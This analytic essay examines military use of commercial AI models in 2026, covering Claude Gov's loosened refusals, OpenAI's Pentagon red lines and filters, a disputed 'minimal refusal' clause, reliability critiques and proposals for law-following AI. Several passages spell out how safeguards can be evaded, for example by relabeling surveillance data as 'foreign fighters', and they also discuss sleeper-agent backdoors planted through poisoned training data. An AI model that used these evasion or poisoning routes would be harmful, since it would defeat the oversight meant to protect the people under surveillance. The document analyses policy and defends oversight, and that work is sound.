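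That last reply was weaker in early 2026 than it sounds. In its complaint, Anthropic cited a report that Claude was then the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Abiri notes that Claude was so deeply integrated into those systems that the military kept using it in Iran after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop. A customer that cannot leave quickly has reason to resent a supplier's conditions. The Pentagon has more choice now that OpenAI and Google have also agreed to classified work, so any one vendor's limits restrict it less.

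The objection also has more force against the limit on surveillance than against the limit on autonomous weapons. On weapons, Anthropic can appeal to what it knows about its own product. Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. It is ordinary for a manufacturer to say that its product is not ready for a particular use. But knowing how Claude fails gives Anthropic no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should permit, so it can hardly expect the government to defer to its expertise there. On surveillance it is acting on conscience, as companies may when they choose what to sell.

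Abiri objects to the company's role from the opposite direction. He credits Anthropic with resisting the government harder than any other major AI company has, but he thinks this is the problem, because the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He wants legislatures, treaties and the public to govern that use.

Abiri cites a 2023 Anthropic experiment as evidence that the public can take part. About a thousand Americans contributed principles for training a model. Their list overlapped with the company's by roughly half, and the resulting model was about as capable and less biased on nine social measures. But the principles were for a general-purpose model, so the experiment is weak evidence that the public could write rules for classified work. Until some public body writes such rules, a company or a defence department will keep deciding,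 and Abiri's argument gives no reason to trust the department more.

### Refusals that outsiders cannot inspect

In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it trains Claude to have, so readers can look up what the public version of Claude should refuse. Abiri quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

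It is unclear how much of this applies to Claude Gov. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that the text is for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it. Anthropic told a journalist that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution." It added that it did not offer alternative constitutions to specialized customers at the time, and that government users still had to follow its usage policy.

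Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the military's Claude and that "perhaps no published rules at all" do. This goes a little further than the evidence, because "don't fully fit" and "wouldn't necessarily" allow for a model that Anthropic trained on most of the text with some parts changed. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov for ten months before the constitution came out, so its first versions must have had some other basis. But Abiri is right about the practical result, which is that a critic can compare an odd refusal by public Claude with the published text, while nobody outside can do the same for Claude Gov.

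A defender of Anthropic could reply that the people who need to know about the loosened refusals already do, because the Pentagon tests each model, and that an adversary might learn from a public list what American analysts use the model for. Both points have some merit. However, the Pentagon is an odd choice of inspector because it wants fewer refusals. Its testers will notice a refusal that gets in an analyst's way but are much less likely to complain that one is missing.

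Secrecy also can't justify publishing nothing. Anthropic could test both versions of Claude on a public set of military questions, such as the one the Army veterans wrote for EdgeRunner AI, and publish how often each one answers without disclosing any classified prompts. It could also say whether Claude Gov still declines requests that no lawful mission would need, such as help covering up the killing of prisoners.

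## The view that the safety-trained model should stay, under vendor-run safeguards

On February 28, 2026, the day after signing its agreement for classified networks, OpenAI said that the armed forces should get a model with its safety training intact and that the vendor should monitor its use. It promised not to supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It also said it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve its models' performance on national security work. Anthropic had loosened its model's refusals and relied on the contract for its two remaining limits, whereas OpenAI accepted a looser contract and planned to rely more on technology and staff.

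OpenAI named three red lines under which the Pentagon may not use its technology for mass surveillance inside the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The company wants several safeguards to enforce these limits at once, so that a filter or an employee may still catch a misuse that the model fails to refuse.

The main attraction of this design is that OpenAI can update a cloud filter fairly quickly when users find a way around it, without waiting for a new model. The design also avoids creating a second, more compliant model that an enemy could steal.

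However, OpenAI's promise rules out a model with no safety training but leaves open how often the military's version refuses, and the statement gives no figure. If the Pentagon's model refuses as often as the public ChatGPT, the sergeant who needs to ask about roadside bombs is no better off. It may refuse him less often, because safety training can teach a model to answer his questions as well as to refuse a stranger's.

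### What the safeguards can detect

Suppose an analyst gives the model a table of phone locations and asks which phones were at a certain mosque on Friday and at an airport on Saturday. If the table contains street addresses in Tulsa, the model might refuse. A filter, often a smaller model trained to recognize particular kinds of request, might block the question or flag it for a person to check. But if the analyst replaces the addresses with numbers and says that the phones belong to foreign fighters, the request contains little that either safeguard could detect.

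Amodei made this objection in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he wrote that a model doesn't have information on whether a human is in the loop, whether its data comes from Americans, or whether anyone consented to its collection. He said getting around a refusal could be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing." He judged such safeguards in military use to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

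The percentages are a rival's guess. Amodei apparently wrote the memo within hours of the news of OpenAI's deal, and Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologized for its tone. His argument is convincing about a single request but weaker about a whole programme, because mass surveillance takes an enormous number of requests. Someone who could see all the traffic might notice thousands of similar tables arriving every hour, even if each looked innocent. If pictures of vehicles arrive every second, day and night, probably no officer is reading the replies.

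The argument is also awkward for Anthropic to make, because the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. A filter that catches only a fifth of misuses still catches more than a contract clause nobody monitors. But watching for patterns requires records, and records on a classified network are sensitive. OpenAI says its setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, but it does not say which records it keeps or who may read them.

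Supplying the model only through the cloud keeps the weights on servers where OpenAI runs the filters, so the Pentagon cannot simply take the model and use it without them. It also keeps the model off "edge" devices, machines in the field, such as drones, that run software on board. OpenAI argues that its agreement could not support a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on the device.

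The first benefit seems real, but the second is doubtful. A model in a distant data centre could pick targets for a connected drone and send it the coordinates. According to the blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic thought the cloud condition made no difference because any such use would run in the cloud anyway. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* describes a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, in which one team plans to use OpenAI models to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. Translating an order is different from choosing a target, so this need not cross the red line. But a filter given only the text of the commands would have trouble detecting when such a project had crossed it.

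Employees with security clearances could in principle notice what a filter misses, because they can ask what a system is for and who checks its output. The Intercept found that the contract amendment of February 27 allows OpenAI engineers to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. But the engineers are there to help the military use the model, so they may not be eager to inspect that use, and they can see only a little of what a department with more than two million service members does. An engineer who found a problem in a classified operation could not freely describe it to colleagues without clearance, including those who would have to decide whether to end the contract.

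The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that might explain how this works, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received about Google and xAI. That is weak evidence that OpenAI negotiated better oversight, because the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks.

### The red lines in the contract

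OpenAI's public red lines are simpler than its published contract language. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a human's approval under the same rules.

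Amodei pointed out in his memo that Hegseth can change the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons by himself. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. Most of the legal opinions thezvi had seen rejected this claim, although he thought it was more likely to hold for autonomous weapons, because the contract cites the Pentagon's directive on them by its 2023 date. But that date appears in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, while the sentence about human control mentions only "Department policy", with no date.

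The surveillance clause had a more immediate problem, because it originally barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which arguably left out data that the government buys. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. With a capable model, an agency could turn such data into detailed files on millions of people without breaking the law.

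After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to Michael to rework the deal. The new wording rules out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported the additions in early March, when nobody had formally signed them.

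Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the new wording was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. But he also showed how a government lawyer could escape it. Intelligence law gives "surveillance" a narrow technical meaning, so the lawyer could say that searching purchased data is merely analysis. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* notes that Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral critic. His point about the definition is still fair, and OpenAI could answer it by publishing the full contract.

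These gaps affect the filters too. The Pentagon's lawyers might decide that searching purchased data is lawful, but OpenAI's filter might block it. Tillipman, quoted in Transformer, asked which provision would then prevail, the one that permits lawful uses or the one that lets OpenAI run its safeguards. She said the answer depends on contract language that is not public. Altman reportedly told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, which suggests that OpenAI does not expect to win many such disputes.

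Some practical evidence supports OpenAI's position. When it agreed earlier in February to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, it accepted "all lawful uses" but planned to supply the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the standard guardrails, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). The Pentagon was evidently willing to accept a product that might refuse some lawful requests, at least for unclassified work. It may be less tolerant of a filter that interrupts an operation. A stricter filter could also count as the sort of unapproved change that the White House, in its June memorandum, told agencies to prevent.

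### The charge against other labs

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It said that other labs, which it did not name, had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies.

The description fits Anthropic and Claude Gov fairly well. The charge against others also has some support, since Albergotti reports that Google and xAI removed some model-level restrictions after accepting the Pentagon's terms. But OpenAI's sentence covers both reducing guardrails and removing them, which are very different.

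Anthropic does not appear to have answered the charge directly. In his memo, Amodei attacks OpenAI's safeguards but does not defend those of Claude Gov. thezvi gave the fullest defence, writing that Claude Gov already had trained refusals, engineers on site, and classifiers that could block requests or flag them for later review. He is probably right that it still refuses some things, but Judge Lin described a monitor that cannot block anything, which contradicts his account of the classifiers.

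OpenAI was also comparing unfinished safeguards with a working product. Fortune (2026) reported on March 2 that OpenAI still planned to build some of the technical systems that would enforce its red lines. Two days later Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", and The Decoder mentions a three-month period for settling such questions. Claude Gov had by then been in use for about a year. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, on May 1. It is unclear whether OpenAI's safeguards changed as a result.

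The two companies were partly arguing about different things. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had negotiated more technical control than Anthropic had, and Anthropic that it had insisted on firmer written limits.

### The "Mission Models" clause

In September 2026 The Intercept published details of contract papers, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, that seem to conflict with OpenAI's promise. Version P00003 of the prototype contract that OpenAI won in 2025 requires work that includes testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The papers don't explain what counts as minimal or which requests the models should stop refusing.

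The demand about refusals was new in P00003, but OpenAI had already offered special models for the military. When it announced the original contract, OpenAI (2025) offered "custom models for national security" on a limited basis, although it said that all uses under the contract had to comply with its usage policies.

On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government both signed a separate form indicating that they agreed that day to an expanded version, numbered P00003. These signatures are the best evidence that OpenAI accepted the clause. But a draft and the final text of an amendment could easily share a number, so the signatures do not prove which wording the two sides agreed to.

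OpenAI says the document is a draft. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the Pentagon had proposed the language, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. He said OpenAI "has never agreed" to a requirement for minimal refusal rates.

The government's explanation changed as the reporters asked more questions. They had requested only final, signed documents, and none of the papers they received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

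Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but he was not sure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full account but later stopped replying. Some days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no firm date. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, later said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI."

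Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's. If the two sides signed the clause on February 6 and replaced it three weeks later, Evans would be wrong, but Bliss would still be right because the earlier version would no longer be active. Both men also denied a particular phrase, so a final text requiring "low" refusal rates, or a model that "answers mission requests", would be consistent with what Bliss said and perhaps with what Evans said.

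The February 27 version, which covers classified networks, does not resolve this. According to The Intercept, it has the same heading about testing and refining OpenAI Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. Work on some kind of special model apparently continued, though the new version may not have kept the definition.

HigherGov, a site that collects procurement records, lists a one-year extension of the agreement to June 2027 and a one-dollar increase in its potential value. This suggests that the parties had completed some amendment by the end of March, but the record does not include the amendment's wording.

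The corrected document does not appear to have become public by early December 2026, and OpenAI did not give the reporters the full contract. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which may make the company less inclined to help it.) The draft explanation is plausible because OpenAI would be foolish to risk a flat denial if the signed text said otherwise, since the lawsuit over the records could still make that text public. But the explanation would be much easier to believe if either side had released the final version.

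### A draft or a signed promise

If the wording was only a draft, the episode supports OpenAI's account of itself. The Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, OpenAI said no, and a few weeks later OpenAI still got an agreement for classified networks. That could give other vendors some encouragement.

Even then, outsiders would not know what a Mission Model is. It might be an ordinary OpenAI model with better knowledge of military terms, or one that refuses much less than ChatGPT without meeting the rejected definition. Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's tools support legitimate national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced." He did not say that they refuse only those uses. If they did, the model would decline far fewer requests than the public version, and OpenAI's position would be much closer to Anthropic's than its criticism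 of other labs implies.

If OpenAI did sign the clause, its denial is false, and it had agreed to much the same reduction in guardrails that it criticized other labs for three weeks later. Even so, OpenAI may never have built such a model or put one on a classified network, because the parties may have dropped the requirement on February 27. It would also still be unclear how permissive the model had to be. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means little or no safeguards, but OpenAI could have read "minimal" as the lowest refusal rate compatible with its red lines.

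A model that seldom refuses could also make sense in OpenAI's design. The sergeant would get his answer, and the filters would screen for the few uses that the company wants to prevent. But the filters would then have to block most of those uses with less help from the model's own refusals. Amodei's objection would matter more, because a filter is no better than a model at distinguishing a table of foreign fighters' phone locations from one of people in Tulsa.

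## The view that general-purpose commercial models are unfit for combat roles

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree about when a model should answer an officer, but all three assume that its answers are good enough for most military work. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, worked on the safety of nuclear and aviation systems before joining OpenAI as a safety engineer. She thinks all three have skipped the question of whether anyone can show that a model trained largely on text from the open internet is reliable enough to help choose targets. If nobody can, how often the model refuses matters much less.

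### The standard for dangerous systems

Khlaaf's argument comes from safety engineering, where the first step is to decide how much risk people will accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) trace this practice to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the atomic bomb "Little Boy" and later worked on nuclear power. Starr proposed that a nuclear plant should never expose anyone to more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. He thought technical experts should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

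Engineers then have to show that a system stays within the limit. They do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against set requirements, since no test could show that vehicles in general are safe. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a good score on general puzzles is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would find targets.

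Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate the usual standards with a scale that rates protective systems by how often they fail when needed, from between one time in ten and one in 100 at the lowest level to at most one in 10,000 at the highest. In the military law test that Johns and colleagues ran, even the best models got nearly one question in twenty wrong, which would put them at the lowest level. The comparison is rough because a wrong exam answer harms nobody, but that error rate is several hundred times the limit for the highest level. Khlaaf and Myers West do not say which level a targeting assistant should reach, and they admit that society could take decades to agree on such limits.

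They also complain that AI companies have changed what "safety" means. Companies often use the word to mean that a model follows human intentions, while engineers use it to mean that a system doesn't harm people, even when it does exactly what someone asked. A refusal rate has little to do with safety in the engineers' sense, since a model that refuses constantly and one that never refuses may both mistranslate the same message.

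### Error rates

*Key Questions on the Role of Technology* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026) quotes Khlaaf as saying in March that generative AI fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". In August she gave a range of 30 to 60 percent in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. She cited no source for either figure. Both are a poor guide to how models perform in targeting, because accuracy varies greatly with the task and even the worst model in the military law test scored much higher.

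Even a small error rate matters at the pace of a modern air campaign. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey write that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. If those systems were right 99 percent of the time, someone would still have to catch about ten bad targets every day.

Errors also accumulate when one program passes its results to another. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group made with the AI Now Institute in July 2026, follows a fictional strike in which one program translates a man's text message, another scores how likely he is to be a fighter, and a third identifies boxes on a truck. If each program were right 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 86 percent of the time. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about a real mistake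 of this kind. A language model that the Israeli military used to translate intercepted Arabic mistranslated a word for a payment as "payload", and people ended up on a target list before someone caught the error.

Human linguists make mistakes too, but Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for judging models because models fail in different and less predictable ways. This is probably the weakest step in their argument. If a model mistranslated half as many messages as the linguists it replaced, an army that refused to use it could kill more people by mistake. A stronger argument would be that one model can repeat the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, which different linguists rarely do.

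Their claim that these models cannot solve tasks outside their training data is also too strong now, since newer models solve problems unlike those they were trained on. But an enemy at war works hard to disguise things, and success on problems with checkable answers is weak evidence that a model can detect such disguises.

### Training data and planted behaviour

A defence supplier normally has to document where a product's components came from, so that an inspector can check that nobody tampered with them. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that nobody can do this for a commercial model. Outsiders can't trace the web pages its training text came from, or the people who wrote its examples and rated its replies.

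An attacker could take advantage of this without breaking into the company. He could publish misleading text where the developer is likely to collect it, and researchers have found ways to guarantee that such text gets into very large datasets. He could also take a job rating replies and reward bad ones on a chosen subject. The result could be a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Such a model might summarize intelligence reports well but leave out any mention of one missile brigade. The Pentagon tests Claude with prompts that imitate real work, but it would find this flaw only if a tester happened to include that brigade.

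The government variants described so far all start from commercial models, so they could inherit planted behaviour as well as refusals. EdgeRunner 20B kept nearly all of its refusals through military fine-tuning, so a contractor cannot assume that further training will remove a behaviour it doesn't know about. Removing the refusals would not help either, because a planted behaviour may not involve refusal.

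The evidence for this danger comes from researchers' demonstrations, and Khlaaf and colleagues do not cite a case in a model used by an armed force. Khlaaf gave a more familiar example in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. In 2025 xAI changed the standing instructions for its model Grok, and Grok began to praise Hitler. But xAI made that change itself, and the result was widely noticed. A customer can guard against such changes by keeping control of the model after delivery, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov, but this does not protect against a behaviour that was already in the weights when the model arrived.

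Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that governments look into building military models without any commercial sources. They concede that such models would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe their outputs might still extract data from them. A military model would presumably also need an enormous amount of text, and the internet is the obvious source.

### Tests tied to a task

Shoker and Dorsey write that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or support for military decisions. They want armed forces to test the whole system, including the data, screens, staff and how fast people must decide. A model that does well with an unhurried tester may do much worse when an operator has seconds to judge each of its thousands of suggestions.

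The Pentagon has instead been cutting back on testing. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop in 2025 that it had just cut its operational testing office in half. The Department of War memo of January 2026 lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, and Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth on such blockers: "we are blowing up these barriers." His demand for new models within 30 days of release also makes safety cases harder to maintain, because each one covers a particular system and engineers would have to redo at least part of it whenever the model changed.

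The Pentagon has its own acceptance tests, and Johns and colleagues have built an exam on military law. But their exam measures what a model knows, not how well a headquarters works when it relies on the model. It also counts any refusal as a failure, so a model gets no credit for declining when it should.

The Pentagon told Congress that, in an Army exercise, new software including an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians near a target by 97 percent. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time doesn't show the validation was accurate.

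### What this implies for government variants

Khlaaf told The Intercept in September 2026 that "minimal refusal" probably meant little or no safeguards. She also said it was worrying that private corporations had the power to make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations", including both targeting recommendations and the guardrails that limit a state's military use.

Her second comment somewhat resembles Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto, but he wants vendors to stand aside so that the department can decide. Khlaaf wants public bodies to set the limits and independent assessors to check whether a system meets them. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products.

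These comments are in some tension, since she regrets the loss of safeguards that she thinks companies should not be setting. She also called existing guardrails "deeply lacking", in a remark republished by the AI Now Institute, and said people had shown how easily they could be compromised. Her position makes most sense if she sees refusals as a weak protection that the Pentagon wants to remove without replacing it with anything better.

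On this view, removing refusals makes an unproven system easier to rely on. An analyst who gets a refusal at least knows the model has failed, but she may well pass on a fluent summary without noticing a mistake in it. She will therefore use a variant that refuses less for more of her work, including work it does badly.

Keeping a model's refusals does not make its other answers reliable. A model may decline to discuss explosives and still misread a reference to a payment as one to a payload. Neither OpenAI's promise to leave safety training intact nor Anthropic's two fixed limits address this problem. Khlaaf called Anthropic's limits "safety theater", the phrase Amodei used for OpenAI's safeguards.

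The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* suggests a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is enough evidence that the systems are safe, which goes much further than any change to refusals. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) is narrower. Its signatories want companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

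### Replies

Much military use of these models has nothing to do with killing. Most of the three million people with access to GenAI.mil presumably want help with memos, schedules and regulations, and a mistake there is usually no worse than in any other large office. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research, similarly accepts language models for drafting and summarizing but considers them a liability where safety rules allow no exceptions. This reply defeats the case for a moratorium on all military uses. It is weaker against the main argument, because translating and summarizing are also staff work, and how much an error matters depends on where the text goes next, as when a translation turned a payment into a payload.

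A second reply is that people check the output. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Israeli mistranslation shows that checking can work. Khlaaf answers that people under pressure tend to accept what a computer recommends, which is known as automation bias. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target. She therefore thinks Anthropic contradicts itself. In his statement for the company, Amodei called frontier systems "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and she infers that they are also too unreliable to recommend targets to people.

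That inference holds only if the human check is nearly worthless. An analyst with an hour and a second source can catch many errors, while one with 20 seconds can catch very few. It may be impossible to find out how well the checks work in practice. A spokesperson quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) said the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. A military that doesn't record which strikes used AI cannot count how often its staff approved an AI system's mistake.

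Defenders of commercial models can also argue that purpose-built ones lag behind. The January memo says the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", and Defense Llama, with its ageing base model, shows how quickly a special version can fall behind. This is a good objection to building military models from scratch, although Khlaaf and colleagues note that a narrow model can be better at a single task. But it does not address assurance, because a model can be more capable without anyone having measured its failures. Khlaaf's worry is about honest officers who rely on a faulty system, so Emil Michael does not answer it by saying, in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

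The strongest reply to this view is that adversaries will use commercial models anyway. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) describes the fear that hesitation will become a strategic liability, but also warns that urgency could lead to deployment before adequate testing. The reply bears directly on how much risk to accept, because it rests on the claim that waiting would be more harmful than the models' mistakes, not on the models being reliable.

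Khlaaf and Myers West respond that the United States set its nuclear safety limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and that unreliable systems would weaken the side that fields them. Both points are fair, but a country can wait longer for a safe power station than for help in finding missile launchers during a war, and Khlaaf and Myers West do not estimate the harm a delay would cause. An army could run smaller tests to help settle this without waiting decades for society to agree on a general limit. For example, it could measure how often one model mistranslates intercepted messages in one dialect, and how many of those errors an analyst catches in 20 seconds or in ten minutes.

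## The view that a military model should refuse unlawful orders

Khlaaf worries mainly about an honest officer who relies on a faulty system. Some legal scholars and AI researchers worry instead about a reliable system that is given unlawful orders, because a model could pass every test Khlaaf wants and still carry them out. Their proposals would let a military model discuss explosives but have it refuse unlawful orders, as armies already require their own people to do.

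American soldiers must obey lawful orders and disobey manifestly unlawful ones, meaning orders that are plainly illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. The duty to disobey is narrow, and a soldier who only has doubts about a strike usually has to go along with it. But it means that anyone who wants to commit an atrocity has to find people willing to carry it out. If a model without that duty takes over soldiers' work, fewer people can refuse.

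### Law-following AI

The fullest legal argument is in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AI agents as systems that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. It argues that agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to.

They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its boss and obeys the law only when breaking it would get the boss into trouble. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police don't stop him. Such an agent would behave well most of the time, but it would break the law whenever the boss stood to gain and was unlikely to suffer for it. Legal immunities often protect governments and their officials from those consequences. A human subordinate may still refuse for fear of prison,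 but an AI agent can't be imprisoned.

Their military example is set in 2032. A president who is losing her race for re-election secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make it look like the work of foreign hackers. A soldier would have had a duty to disobey that order, even if the president were immune from prosecution, a point on which lawyers disagree.

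O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to test agents before giving them sensitive work, and to deploy only those that reach a minimum score for obeying the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the same demand in a shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. The scholars want the agent to read the law itself, and sometimes consult a human lawyer, instead of relying on programmers to translate a few laws into code. The agent would not have to obey every minor rule, and it might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal.

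This view assumes that models can apply the law well enough to identify unlawful orders. The scholars cite a benchmark on which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time. Newer models are better, and the best ones did well on the military law exam that Johns and colleagues set. Such models should be able to recognize the murder of a candidate as a crime, but perhaps not to judge whether a difficult air strike is lawful.

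A harder question is whose reading of the law the agent should follow. A president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If a military model must accept them, a president can make it follow unlawful orders by finding a lawyer willing to call them lawful. If the model may reject them, a machine can overrule an elected government, and Hegseth would presumably object to that even more than to a veto for Anthropic. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question open. They suggest that an agent might predict how a court would rule, but note that many rules binding the executive never come before a court. Most targeting decisions probably don't either. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their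 ideas without claiming a consensus.

A law-following model would also help with anything the law permits. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for acts that become harmful only when machines do them on a huge scale. The lawful mass surveillance that worries Amodei is an example. Preventing it would require a new law or a limit in the vendor's contract.

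### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) begins with the fact that even dictators depend on other people. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies, where soldiers tend to stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Someone who commanded armed robots that obeyed only him would not have to persuade any soldiers. He would not need to control the whole army either, since sixty troops were enough to remove the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

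Davidson and colleagues don't expect an army to buy robots designed for a coup. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. This oversight is easy to make because designers currently build military AI to follow instructions and leave legality to the human operators. The researchers want fully autonomous systems to judge legality themselves, and sometimes to refuse an order even when a military leader insists that it is legal.

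Another, more tentative proposal is that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, so human soldiers would have to deal with any human insurrection. Several independent groups would test the systems in a wide range of scenarios before deployment. The other proposals don't depend on the model refusing orders. No one person would control too many weapons, moving large groups of them would require several people's approval, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. The military would buy from several suppliers and keep an off-switch that works even if the model misbehaves.

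These outside checks matter because a leader who controls the army might have its models retrained. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. They hope that others would resist, and that many people would attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity.

The argument is much stronger for machines that replace soldiers than for office software. If a drone's model refuses to fire, the drone doesn't fire, whereas an officer whose planning assistant refuses to help with a coup can write the plan himself. Even so, an assistant that helps him may reduce the number of colleagues he needs, and so the number who might report him.

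### What GenAI.mil said about a second strike

A widely shared episode from December 2025 seems to show a military model with this kind of judgment. On December 9, the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil with a version of Google's Gemini. Wilkins, in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was*, describes a screenshot posted on Reddit soon afterwards.

The user asked the chatbot to pretend that he was a commander who had ordered a missile strike on a boat he suspected of carrying drugs. In this scenario, the missile destroyed the boat, and he ordered a second strike to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. He asked whether any of this violated Defense Department policy. The chatbot answered that several of the actions clearly would, and would also violate the laws of armed conflict. It described the second order as "an unambiguously illegal order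 that a service member would be required to disobey."

The question closely resembled a real attack on September 2. In *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike*, Anderson and Orpett (2025) recount a Washington Post report that, before the attack, Hegseth had given a verbal order to "kill everybody". They argue that the administration's actions raise serious legal concerns even if he gave no such order.

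An anonymous screenshot is weak evidence, as Wilkins says. But the news site Straight Arrow News asked a military source with access to the chatbot, who got a similar answer, so GenAI.mil probably gave such answers when it launched. This is little evidence about ChatGPT and Grok, which joined the platform later.

The headline on Wilkins's article overstates the exchange, because the user asked about an imaginary commander and supplied all the important facts himself. More importantly, the chatbot gave the legal opinion he wanted and didn't refuse anything. According to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025), the platform is for work such as writing documents and doing research, so it was unlikely to receive a strike order.

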